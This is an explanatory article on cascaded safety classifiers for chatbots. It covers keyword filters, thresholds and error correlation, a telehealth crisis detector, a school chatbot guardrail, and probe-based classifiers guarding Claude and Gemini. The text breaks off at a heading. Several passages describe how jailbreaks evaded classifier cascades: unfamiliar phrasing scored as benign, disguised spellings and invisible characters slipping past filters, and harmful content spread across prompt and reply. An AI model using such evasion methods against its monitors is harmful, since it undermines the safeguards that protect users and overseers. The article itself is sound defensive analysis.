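# Cascaded safety classifiers in conversational AI: keyword filters, zero-temperature classifiers and repeated checks across a conversation

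## What a safety cascade is and how its errors and costs combine

A safety cascade is a sequence of classifiers that screens messages in a conversational AI system for risk. The cheapest check runs on every message, and each later stage, which is slower and more accurate, runs only on messages the previous stage could not settle. Operators use cascades to find users who may be in danger, such as someone with suicidal thoughts, and users who may be dangerous, such as someone who wants help with a cyberattack. They check in stages mostly to save money. Nearly all messages are harmless, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that having a second language model of similar capability monitor every interaction could double the cost.

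Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his rent is killing him and asks for a letter telling his landlord he will not renew the lease. Over the next hour he asks how to move his dog's registration into his sister's name and whether he can add a beneficiary to his savings account online. He mentions that he slept properly last night for the first time in months, now that everything is settled. Then he asks for a few warm lines for a card his sister should open next weekend. Each message is ordinary on its own, but together they could come from a man putting his affairs in order before he ends his life, or from one who is moving abroad.

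A keyword list, a common first stage, might hold phrases such as "kill myself" and "killing me". The opening message matches, so it goes to a classifier, a language model instructed to judge whether a text shows risk. The classifier correctly clears it as a complaint about rent. The other four messages contain no listed phrase, so the classifier never runs on them. Only a later recheck, which scores the whole conversation again as new messages arrive from the user or the assistant, has all the evidence. The recheck helps only if something other than the keyword list triggers it, because one that waits for a keyword would not run during the last four messages, where the signs of risk appear.

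### Thresholds and error rates

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, such as risky or safe. Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 and flag the input if the score is above a threshold. Sensitivity, also called recall or the detection rate in machine-learning papers, is the share of risky cases that a classifier flags. Specificity is the share of safe cases that it leaves unflagged. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it wrongly flags, which equals one minus the specificity. Lowering the threshold catches more risky cases but also flags more safe ones, so choosing a threshold sensibly requires deciding how bad each kind of error is.

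Developers weigh missed cases against false alarms differently depending on the setting. Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024) describes a detector of crisis messages at the online mental health company Cerebral, whose developers and clinicians judged a missed crisis 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If the detector's scores were accurate probabilities, that ratio would put the threshold for flagging a message at 1/21, a little under 5%. Kramár and colleagues, who built detectors for cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini, instead weighted errors on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Both choices look defensible, because a false alarm at Cerebral took up some of a reviewer's time, while one on a general assistant may interrupt someone with a legitimate request, and most assistants have many such users.

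Sensitivity and specificity do not settle how many of the alerts will be real. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are truly risky, and it depends on how common risk is. Write f for the share of all messages that are risky, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Then, in the formula that Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, use for medical tests,

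PPV = f × Se / (f × Se + (1 − f) × (1 − Sp)).

A classifier with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate has a PPV of 99% when half of the messages are risky. When one message in a thousand is risky, its PPV is about 9%. Test sets tend to contain a much higher share of risky examples than live traffic does. For example, attacks make up 55% of the main data set in Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* Precision (PPV) measured on such a set is close to useless for predicting what share of alerts will be real in a deployed system.

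### Three verdicts and two thresholds

A single threshold gives two verdicts, flag or allow. A stage in a cascade needs a third, escalate, which passes the message to the next stage. In GuardChain, the pipeline that Majhi and colleagues built against jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), every stage can return block, allow or escalate. In a system meant to protect the user, the positive verdict is better called "flag" than "block", because it should not shut out a person in crisis but lead to a crisis response, such as a question about the user's safety or a helpline number.

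The rule behind the verdicts uses a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂. For a score s, a stage will

- allow if s ≤ τ₁,
- escalate if τ₁ < s < τ₂,
- flag if s ≥ τ₂.

A cascade can run its second check only when the first score falls between two thresholds, and Kramár and colleagues state the rule in essentially this form. GuardChain sets the thresholds at 0.35 and 0.65. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies a symmetric version inside a single model, which computes the terms that need more compute only while the score lies between τ and 1 − τ. Medicine has a similar rule called "believe the extreme", in which only patients with an indeterminate first result take the second test (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, 2024).

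A keyword list is a special case because it has no intermediate scores. The designer can allow text that contains no listed keyword, escalate text that does, and leave flagging to later stages. The last stage cannot escalate, so it must return a verdict. If this stage is a language model, operators often run it at temperature zero so that the same text gets the same verdict.

The two-threshold rule assumes that the next stage does better on the uncertain cases, which may not be true. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) pair a probe (a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects) with a larger expert model. They report groups of inputs on which the expert's score was on average worse than the probe's. To address this, they train another small model to predict how much an expert call would improve the score, and escalate based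 on that prediction. On four safety data sets, this beat escalation by uncertainty over much of the range of budgets. The two-threshold rule is still simpler and needs no extra model.

### A worked example

Suppose one million messages arrive, of which 1,000 are risky. Stage one has a sensitivity of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It escalates 980 of the risky messages and 49,950 of the 999,000 safe ones, for a total of 50,930, and allows the rest. Stage two has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 931 of the 980 risky messages that reach it and about 500 of the safe ones. Overall sensitivity is therefore 93.1%, and PPV is 931 out of 1,431, or about 65%.

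Stage two alone, run on all traffic, would catch 950 risky messages and wrongly flag 9,990 safe ones, for a PPV of about 9%. By comparison, the cascade misses 19 more risky messages but raises about 9,500 fewer false alarms. If people review the alerts, they have 1,431 to read instead of 10,940.

The general formulas for two stages in series, where a message must trip both in order to end up flagged, are simple products:

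overall sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂ = 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931

overall false-positive rate = (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

Each added stage lowers both the false-positive rate and the sensitivity. The design works because the false-positive rate falls much faster, provided that the early stages miss very little.

Now let stage one cost 1 unit per message and stage two 100 units. The average cost per message is

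cost = c₁ + e × c₂ = 1 + 0.05093 × 100 ≈ 6.1 units,

where e is the share of messages that stage one escalates. Böttcher and colleagues derive the same share when they count how many second tests a screening programme needs: e = f × Se₁ + (1 − f) × (1 − Sp₁). Risk is so rare in the example that e is almost entirely the false-positive rate of stage one. Raise that rate from 5% to 10% and the average cost goes to about 11 units; cut it to 1% and the cost drops to about 2. The ratio of 100 to 1 is not far-fetched either. Majhi and colleagues estimate $0.17 per million requests for their cheapest classifier, which works from word frequencies, and $13.54 for their most expensive one, a fine-tuned language model. That is a factor of 80, and a keyword list should cost less still.

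Stage one's sensitivity has little effect on the cost, but it limits how many risky messages the system can catch. Even a perfect stage two would catch only the 980 of the 1,000 risky messages that stage one passes on. The usual advice is therefore to tune the pre-screen to miss as little as possible and to tolerate its false alarms, which the next stage can remove. Medical screening follows the same order. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* gives the example of HIV testing, in which everybody gets a highly sensitive test and those who test positive then get a highly specific and possibly more expensive one.

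In machine learning, the idea goes back to the face detector that Viola and Jones described in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001). They credit Rowley and colleagues with an earlier system in which a fast network pre-screened images for a slower one. An image has around 50,000 windows in which a face might sit, and at most a few dozen faces. Viola and Jones's follow-up paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, explains why cascades suit such rare targets. It may be impossible to build a simple classifier that is accurate, but possible to build one that almost never misses a face and wrongly passes half of everything else. If each of ten stages passes 99% of the faces and 30% of the non-faces that reach it, the cascade keeps about 90% of the faces and about six in a million of the non-faces.

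The journal version also gives a general formula for the average computation per input, which is the sum of each stage's computation multiplied by the share of inputs that reach it. In the same paper, Viola and Jones compared a single large classifier with a cascade of ten small ones that used the same total number of image features. Accuracy differed little, but the cascade was nearly ten times faster.

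### When the stages make the same mistakes

Viola and Jones define each stage's error rates "on the examples that get through to it", which makes the product formulas exact. In practice, a developer often has error rates for each classifier from separate tests on general data. Multiplying those rates assumes that the two stages err independently, meaning that stage two is no more likely to flag a safe message that stage one wrongly flagged than any other safe message. That assumption is probably false. A message such as "this deadline makes me want to die" matches a keyword list, and it is also the kind of safe message that a language model is most likely to misjudge. Viola and Jones observed the same effect in face detection, where inputs that pass the first stage are harder than typical ones, so later stages have higher false-positive rates at a given detection rate.

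How much could this change the example? If nothing at all is known about the dependence between two tests, the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, which Böttcher and colleagues set out for combined medical tests, still bound the result. Applied to the figures above, they put overall sensitivity between 93% and 95%. They put the number of false flags anywhere between 0 and 9,990. So the sensitivity of the cascade is fairly safe from the independence assumption, and its PPV is not safe at all. (The cost is entirely safe, since it depends only on what stage one escalates.)

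The upper bound is an extreme case, but even a weak correlation between the errors of the two stages lowers the PPV sharply. The standard correction adds a covariance term to each product, as in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep. A correlation of 0.1 raises the false flags from 500 to about 2,670 and cuts the PPV from 65% to 26%. At a correlation of 0.25, the PPV is 14%, compared with 9% for stage two alone, so the cascade loses most of its apparent gain in precision, although it still costs a sixteenth as much as stage two alone.

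There is little evidence on how strongly the errors of real safety classifiers correlate. Majhi and colleagues compared a word-frequency classifier with a small neural network on 5,924 prompts and found that 23% of their errors overlapped. They take this as confirmation that the two fail on different inputs and are worth combining, but it is also consistent with considerable dependence. Each classifier was wrong on roughly 4% of the prompts, so if their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on only about 2% of the prompts that at least one got wrong. The observed overlap is about ten times that, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. The two classifiers do complement each other, but multiplying their error rates would badly overestimate the precision of the pair.

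No later stage can repair a miss at stage one. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that in medicine, a sick patient who gets a false negative on an insensitive first test never takes the second, however good it is. The worked example accounts for such misses, with 20 lost cases in 1,000, but it cannot account for a drop in stage one's sensitivity when the traffic changes.

GuardChain is a severe example of this problem. Majhi and colleagues trained its classifiers on jailbreaks from four collections and tested them on attacks from five others with different phrasing and structure. The lightweight middle stage gave 72% of the unfamiliar attacks a confidently benign score, outside the band that triggers escalation, so the stronger last stage never ran on them. The full pipeline reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV) of 0.573, while the last stage alone reached 0.981 on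 all the same prompts. Widening the escalation margin from 0.05 to 0.15 had already raised the pipeline's score from 0.478, but no moderate widening will catch an attack that scores close to zero.

The 0.981 figure is somewhat suspect because the test set contained 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 0.985. The paper's accuracy and sensitivity figures imply that the last stage wrongly flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts, which would be intolerable in a live service. This weakens the case for using the last stage in a product, but it doesn't affect the finding that the middle stage made confident errors, which a cascade that escalates only uncertain cases cannot catch.

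A pre-screen can also make classification worse on familiar traffic. On prompts from the same collections as the training data, the middle stage had an F1 of 0.968 alone and 0.909 with a regular-expression filter (a list of text patterns, similar to a keyword list) in front of it. The filter decided 18% of the prompts by itself. A filter that could only allow or escalate prompts would at least not have added false alarms.

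### Checks in parallel

The alternative to a series is to run several checks side by side and flag a message if any one of them does. The formulas swap roles. If the checks err independently,

overall sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se₁) × (1 − Se₂)

overall specificity = Sp₁ × Sp₂.

With the two classifiers from the example, sensitivity rises to 99.9% and false flags rise to about 59,000. All the arrangements below handle the same million messages, of which 1,000 are risky.

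| Arrangement | Risky messages flagged | Safe messages flagged | PPV | Average cost per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 980 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 1 |
| Stage two alone | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 100 |
| Series, independent errors | 931 | 500 | 65% | 6.1 |
| Series, error correlation 0.1 | 934 | 2,670 | 26% | 6.1 |
| Parallel, independent errors | 999 | 59,440 | 1.7% | 101 |

Correlation also undermines parallel checks, mainly by limiting their sensitivity. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice, with either positive result counting. One test had a sensitivity of 90%, and two independent tests would have reached 99%. The combined sensitivity was still 90%, because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. The data included only ten cancers, so the example illustrates the effect more than it measures it, but the mechanism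 is general. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* states that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among the people whom the first one cleared. A backup check will therefore catch fewer of the first stage's misses than its overall sensitivity suggests.

Rechecking a conversation as it grows is a parallel arrangement in this sense, carried out over time. Each recheck can catch something the message-by-message cascade let through, but it can also raise a false alarm. In the invented chat, running the same classifier again on the last message alone would add almost nothing, because a request for a few lines on a card is harmless by itself. Rechecking the conversation can help because the input covers the lease, the dog, the savings account and the card together.

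## Keyword filters as the first stage: a telehealth message system and its successors

In October 2022 Cerebral, the telehealth company mentioned earlier, ran a keyword filter over every chat message its patients sent, about 102,000 that month. Messages that matched the list went to a statistical classifier, and those the classifier flagged went to a crisis specialist. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, called Crisis Message Detector 1 (CMD-1). The system is dated, since it predates ChatGPT by a month, but the paper reports how each stage performed on live traffic.

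Cerebral served more than 200,000 patients, who used the chat to reschedule appointments, ask about medication, and sometimes say that they wanted to die. Before CMD-1, patients waited more than nine hours on average for a response. CMD-1 screened messages for suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence, and self-injury without suicidal intent.

### The word list and the classifier behind it

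Experts compiled the list by hand. It held 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages, including "feel terrible", "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts". Software reduced each word to its dictionary form, so "ran" and "runs" both matched "run". The developers added terms as they found more crisis messages. Many of the terms are mild, which suits a first stage.

The list also made it practical to label training data. Fewer than 1% of messages were crises, so reading messages at random would have wasted most of the labellers' time. The filter kept 4,050 of 54,263 patient messages, but only 17 of the first 596 matching messages that the team labelled were crises. The team then used a log of known crises and labelled what those patients had written in the seven days before each one. Of these 606 messages, 365 were crises. The final set had 1,202 messages, 32% of them crises. The team trained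 the classifier on 721 and kept 481 for a first test.

The second stage was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a text's features into a probability. Its features were the frequencies of words and of phrases up to five words long. Unlike the keyword filter, which treats every match alike, the regression can learn that some phrases signal a crisis far more often than others, and that some words make a crisis less likely.

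To set the threshold, the team asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid one missed crisis. They settled on 20 after discussion. If the model's probabilities were accurate, that ratio would imply a threshold of just under 5%, and a 1% threshold would be right only if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The team used 1%, which it had chosen by searching for the lowest total cost. The scores were poorly calibrated in the first test, so the two thresholds would not necessarily match. Swaminathan told Stanford HAI that the clinicians who use the alerts should choose the cutoff, not the people who build the model. That seems right for choosing the ratio, but someone still has to check that the threshold reflects it.

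### How CMD-1 did in its two tests

In the retrospective test on 481 held-out messages, CMD-1 had a sensitivity of 99%, a specificity of 12% and a PPV of 35%. It reached that sensitivity by flagging about 440 of the messages, and its PPV was only slightly higher than the 33% that flagging all of them would have given.

The prospective test covered all 102,471 patient messages from October 2022. Sensitivity was about 97% and PPV was 66%. The table shows what happened to the messages at each stage of the cascade. Its last row is calculated from the published rates.

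| Stage | Messages | Known crises among them | Share that were crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patient messages | 102,471 | 533 | 0.5% |
| Matched the keyword list | 9,795 | 529 | 5.4% |
| Flagged by the regression | about 780 | 516 | 66% |

The filter alone would have sent specialists over 300 messages a day. The regression cut that to about 25 but missed 13 known crises. The paper's headline specificity of 97% matches only the second stage, which handled the harder messages. The same counts give about 99.7% for the whole cascade.

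Swaminathan and colleagues argue that the classifier did so much better in live use because the safe messages were easier to classify. Many of the safe messages in the first test came from patients who were days away from a crisis, such as one who wrote "I used to want things, now I don't want anything". Safe messages in ordinary traffic are more like "Thanks for helping me meet with someone." The explanation is plausible and a little worrying, because it suggests that the classifier could tell a patient in trouble from a patient with a scheduling problem, but was poor at identifying which of a troubled patient's messages signaled the crisis.

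To check this explanation further, they removed safe messages at random until crisis messages were as common as in the first test, and the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.82. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen crisis message scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Removing safe messages at random should leave that chance about the same, so something else in the procedure probably caused the drop.

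The sensitivity figure is the least reliable result because the paper gives two counts of the crises that the keyword filter missed, 4 in its failure analysis and 28 in its table of message characteristics. If 4 is correct, the filter caught 99.3% of crises and the cascade about 97%. If 28 is correct, those figures fall to 95% and about 93%.

Both counts may also be too low, because nobody labelled the 92,676 messages that the filter cleared. The team counted a miss only if chat staff noticed the message and passed it to a crisis specialist. Company policy required staff to pass on such messages, and the team expected the count to be nearly complete. But if one in a thousand of the cleared messages was a crisis that nobody reported, the cascade's sensitivity would have been about 82%.

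The improvement in response time is much more convincing. The daily median time from a patient's message to triage by a specialist was between 8 and 13 minutes, down from an average of over nine hours. Nearly all of the remaining wait came from the software, which collected new messages only every ten minutes. Specialists typically dealt with an alert within a minute of its appearing. The comparison is between a median and an average and has no control group, but neither flaw could plausibly account for a difference that large. The study did not measure suicide attempts or hospital stays, so it is unknown whether faster triage reduced them. Crisis messages that the filter missed still had to wait for the ordinary chat staff.

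### What replaced the word list

Swaminathan and colleagues suggested that a large language model might raise the PPV. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a system that uses one, built by Verily, the health technology company where most of them work. It also has two stages, but they describe no keyword filter. In the first stage, a language model classifies whether a message shows a crisis, and the second stage sorts the crises into types such as suicide, abuse or psychosis. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises, the first stage had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%.

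Nelson and colleagues project a PPV of 72% if 2% of messages are crises. At Cerebral's rate of about 0.5%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 39%, well below the 66% that CMD-1 achieved in deployment. The comparison is crude because simulated messages may be easier or harder to classify than real ones, but it suggests that a keyword filter followed by a simple classifier could keep false alarms low, and that replacing both with a language model would not necessarily produce fewer. The language model's advantage would have to come from catching crises that the keyword filter misses.

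Some newer products still use keyword triggers. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* describes CARES-MDD, a Cantonese chatbot built on a language model for people with depression in Hong Kong. If a user writes a listed term such as "suicidal", "death" or "giving up", the software suspends the chat and shows crisis hotlines. It has no second stage to check whether "death" refers to the user's own death or someone else's.

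### EGS: scoring each keyword

The Educational Guardrail System (EGS), a safety layer for chatbots used by schoolchildren, replaces some of the expert judgement behind a word list with a statistic. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, started with about 20,000 harmful keywords and ranked them by how much likelier each one is to appear in unsafe text than in safe text. The score is

S = [(U₁ + α) / (U₀ + α)] ÷ [(B₁ + α) / (B₀ + α)],

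where U₁ and U₀ are the numbers of unsafe examples with and without the keyword, B₁ and B₀ are the same counts for safe examples, and α is a small constant, usually 1.

If the keyword "hate speech" appeared in 239 of 10,000 unsafe examples and 11 of 10,000 safe ones (invented counts), the odds of seeing it would be 240/9,762, or about 0.0246, in unsafe text and 12/9,990, or about 0.0012, in safe text. Its score is the ratio of these odds, about 20. The constant α prevents division by zero when a keyword never appears in safe text, and it keeps rare words from ranking highest by chance. A keyword seen once in unsafe text and never in safe text would score 2 instead of infinity.

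Fei and colleagues describe the score as approximating the odds that a keyword belongs to the unsafe category, which holds when safe and unsafe examples are equally common. If only one query in a thousand is unsafe, about 2% of the queries flagged by a keyword with a score of 20 will be unsafe. For half of the flagged queries to be unsafe, the keyword would need a score of around 1,000.

The team found that "hate speech", "commit crimes" and "having sex" can all score highly, even though pupils use them in ordinary questions about law, civics and health. Keeping the top 5% of the ranking, about 1,000 keywords, worked better than keeping 1%, 10% or 20%. Expert reviewers then removed noisy terms and added missing ones, guided partly by feedback from live use, and ended up with 350 keywords.

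The 350 severe keywords run first and stop a query outright. Other queries go to a neural classifier, which scores each sentence separately and keeps the highest score, so that one harmful sentence cannot hide in a long text. (The drawback is that it cannot see a risk that only several sentences together reveal.) EGS then sorts the query into one of three levels:

- low risk, with a score of 0.04 or less, which goes straight to the chatbot,
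- medium risk, between 0.04 and 0.92,
- high risk, above 0.92, which EGS blocks.

The remaining, more ambiguous keywords come into play only after the classifier has judged the context.

When a score is middling, EGS changes the chatbot's answer, whereas the two-threshold rule described earlier sends the text to a better classifier. A small language model picks one of seven risk categories, such as bullying or mental illness, and EGS adds matching instructions to the chatbot's prompt. A pupil who asks for urban horror stories gets a gentle explanation of why these can disturb sleep, and some safer suggestions. Such a wide middle band is tolerable because a false alarm there gives the pupil a somewhat preachy answer rather than a refusal.

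On the team's own test set, EGS reached an F1 score of 0.852, against 0.736 for the better of two existing safety models. It did worse than that model on XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution (0.904 against 0.951), which Fei and colleagues attribute to deliberately stricter standards for children. These results are weak evidence about the keyword lists, because the experiments switch the lists and the classifier on and off together, and the severe list overlaps by less than 1% with the keywords in the benchmarks. EGS is in live use, but the paper gives no figures on what the lists catch in that setting.

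### GuardChain: measuring what the filter adds

GuardChain, the jailbreak detector, does allow a comparison with and without its filter. It extends PromptScreen, a pipeline from December 2025 that used a single simple classifier. GuardChain's first stage is a set of regular expressions for common attack phrases and fragments of computer commands. The second is LightGBM, a collection of decision trees that works mainly from word frequencies and runs on an ordinary processor (CPU). The last is Mamba-130M, a small neural network that runs on a graphics processor (GPU).

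Majhi and colleagues report these results on 5,924 prompts from the same collections as the training data:

| Arrangement | F1 | Average latency | Prompts reaching the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 49 ms | 0% |
| Filter and LightGBM | 0.909 | 32 ms | 0% |
| Filter, LightGBM and Mamba | 0.911 | 33 ms | 1.9% |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 24 ms | 100% |

The filter saves an average of 17 milliseconds per prompt because it decides 18% of prompts in under a millisecond each. But accuracy is lower with the filter, as noted earlier, and the published scores imply roughly 400 more errors than without it. If the filter caused all the extra errors, it was wrong on nearly two in five of the prompts it decided.

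The full cascade is also slower and less accurate than the GPU model alone, but it costs less. The published prices imply a cost of about $2.40 per million prompts, against $6.80 for Mamba alone. However, the paper's cheapest classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), costs $0.17 per million and reaches an F1 of 0.964 on these prompts in 3.4 milliseconds. So on familiar traffic, running the SVM on every prompt is more accurate, faster and cheaper than using the three-stage cascade.

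The SVM does badly on unfamiliar attacks, and the GPU stage is necessary there. GuardChain escalated 20.3% of those prompts to the GPU, compared with 1.9% of familiar prompts and 3.8% of prompts disguised with swapped letters, typos and invisible characters. The filter caught only one of the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks. It settled only about 4.5% of disguised prompts, a quarter of its usual share, presumably because altered spellings no longer matched its patterns.

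The 23% overlap in errors discussed earlier is between the SVM and Mamba, so it says nothing about the filter.

### What a word list is good for

The usual argument for keyword filters is speed, but it has weakened. A keyword list needs almost no memory and checks a message in well under a millisecond. That is a big saving over a large language model, but it saves hardly any money over an SVM that costs 17 cents per million messages.

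A better argument for a keyword list is that it is easy to audit. Anyone can read its 275 terms, see which one caused an alert and add one that is missing. When Swaminathan and colleagues reviewed the four misses in their failure analysis, they found phrases that the list lacked, such as "ER", "tired of being alive" and "not exist". Each takes a minute to add, whereas a similar gap in a neural network might require new training data. But a new term can also cause false alerts, as "ER" would if a patient asked about an ER bill, and developers can only add phrases from misses that somebody noticed.

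The strongest argument for a keyword filter is that a listed phrase triggers it every time, whatever the surrounding text, which a classifier can't guarantee. In tests by Nelson and colleagues, OpenAI's general moderation model missed 523 of 900 simulated crisis messages. Only about 80 of the 900 were ambiguous, so the model must have missed at least 440 that stated the risk openly. Many of these probably concerned problems it was not designed to detect, such as neglect. An operator who relies on a general-purpose model could still catch some of these messages with a short list of phrases.

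But the guarantee covers only the exact words on the list, and people in distress often use others. Nelson and colleagues' test messages included slang such as "unalive" for suicide and "relief lines" for self-harm scars. Such terms also change. In *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies*, Badawi, Aitken and colleagues (2026) analysed 703,975 text conversations with the Canadian service Kids Help Phone and found that young people increasingly describe distress in language that does not fit a fixed set of labels. They studied topic labels, not keyword filters, but a fixed list of words should become outdated at least as fast.

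Cerebral's data show no such problem among its youngest patients, aged 18 to 21, for whom sensitivity was 98%. But that figure is based on about 40 crises, and it excludes any slang that both the filter and the staff missed.

Indirect distress is harder still to detect. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) compared moderation services and language models at grading suicide risk. Passive ideation, such as a wish not to wake up, was the hardest class for all of them, with F1 scores between 0.15 and 0.32. The class had only 54 examples. Confusing it with a neighbouring grade also counted as an error, so the low scores overstate how often a system would miss such a message entirely. Still, the results suggest that replacing a word list with a language model will not solve the problem.

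*Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that language models often gave neutral or even instructional answers to indirect messages, such as a question about where to get rope, although they could label the same messages as signs of a crisis. A chatbot may therefore fail to act on signs it can recognise, which is a good reason to run a separate classifier on messages without any alarming words.

There is little evidence for languages other than English. Nelson and colleagues tested only English, as did Majhi and colleagues, and Fei and colleagues list multilingual input as a weakness of EGS. A word list at least fails predictably, because it catches nothing in a language it doesn't cover.

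The best-measured weakness of keyword filters is that they match innocent messages. At Cerebral, 95% of the messages that matched the list were not crises. Fei and colleagues give examples that a cruder list would flag, including a question about how "killer T cells" attack infected cells and another about how to "kill" "zombie child processes" on a computer. How much such matches matter depends on what the system does next. In CMD-1, they take a fraction of a second of computing. If a list as broad as Cerebral's had suspended the chat, as CARES-MDD does, it would have interrupted about one message in ten.

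### Gate or extra trigger

A keyword list can serve as a gate that must fire before anything else runs, or as an extra trigger beside a classifier that sees every message. Most of the objections about slang and indirect distress apply to the gate, because a message that an extra trigger misses still reaches the classifier.

CMD-1 used a gate for reasons that no longer apply. The gate made labelling manageable, and because the classifier then learned only from messages that matched the list, its scores on other messages would have been unreliable. The gate also spared the specialists some false alarms. If the classifier had wrongly flagged the cleared messages at the same rate as the matched ones, removing the gate would have added about 2,700 false alarms in the month, though the true number would probably have been much lower because the cleared messages were typically half as long and more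 routine. Saving computation was not an important reason, since a logistic regression needs very little. A developer who starts today can use a language model that needs no such training set, or replace the gate with a classifier that also needs little computation. The therapy chatbot Ash, for example, has a first stage based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

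The two roles also call for different lists. A gate needs a long list that includes vague entries like "feel terrible", because later stages can't catch what it misses and its false alarms do little harm. If a keyword triggers action on its own, nothing corrects a false alarm, so the list should be short and limited to phrases with almost no innocent use. EGS comes close to this division. It acts on 350 severe keywords alone, but on thousands of ambiguous ones only after the classifier has processed the context. In CARES-MDD, by contrast, the word "death" can stop a conversation.

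A safer trigger would only escalate, sending any message with an explicit phrase to the most accurate classifier, even if an earlier one had confidently cleared it. This adds little computation when the list is short, and it adds a false alarm only if the final classifier makes one. It could also correct some of the confident errors that a cascade normally lets through, though how many depends entirely on the list. With GuardChain's patterns, it would have corrected at most one error among the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks.

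## Cascades that start from the model's internal activations: Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini

Keyword lists and word-frequency classifiers take little compute because they use very little of the information in a text. A chatbot's own model uses far more of it, and developers can reuse some of the model's computation as a first stage with almost no extra processing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built cascades this way. Their systems detect people who want help with weapons or cyberattacks, not people in crisis, so they have to withstand deliberate evasion.

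### What a probe is

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A linear probe is a logistic regression like the one in CMD-1, but its inputs are these activations instead of word frequencies.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with an imaginary AI that has three neurons. A researcher gives it texts about cats and averages the activations to get [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The researcher can then use these numbers as weights, multiplying each activation from a new text by the matching weight and adding the results. Activations of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] would give 0.665, which suggests the text is about cats, while [0.1, 0.9, 0] would give only 0.08. A safety probe can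 have over 100,000 weights rather than three, and training sets them to separate harmful examples from harmless ones.

In symbols, the probability of harm is

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and σ the function that turns any number into a probability. The total before conversion, w · a + b, is the logit. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, 2 to 88% and −3 to about 5%.

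Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate how much computation a probe adds for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. Obtaining the activations takes no extra computation, since the chatbot already computes them to write its answer.

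Probes have practical drawbacks. A probe's weights fit one model's activations, so a new version of the chatbot needs a new probe. A company that builds its product on someone else's model, through an interface that returns only text, cannot use a probe.

### From two classifiers to one

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, are language models fine-tuned to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers write a "constitution" of rules about what Claude may and may not help with, and generate synthetic training examples from it. By Anthropic's account, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute use by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

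That generation used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, got past both by spreading or disguising harmful content so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful alone. Such attacks also made Claude less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, find this only slightly reassuring, because if some attacks reduce capability far less than others, attackers can probably find new ones that reduce it even less.

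Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates a reply together with its prompt. It scores the prompt, then rescores the exchange after each batch of tokens in the reply, so it can stop a harmful reply partway through. The team needed no special training to build it. They gave the existing input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, the reply as well as the prompt. The new arrangement used about 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model now had to process every reply.

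To compare the systems, Anthropic paid outside red-teamers bounties of up to $35,000. It gave them eight weapons-related questions and asked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all of them. Language models graded the answers against a list of key facts for each question. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

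Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

### A smaller model in front

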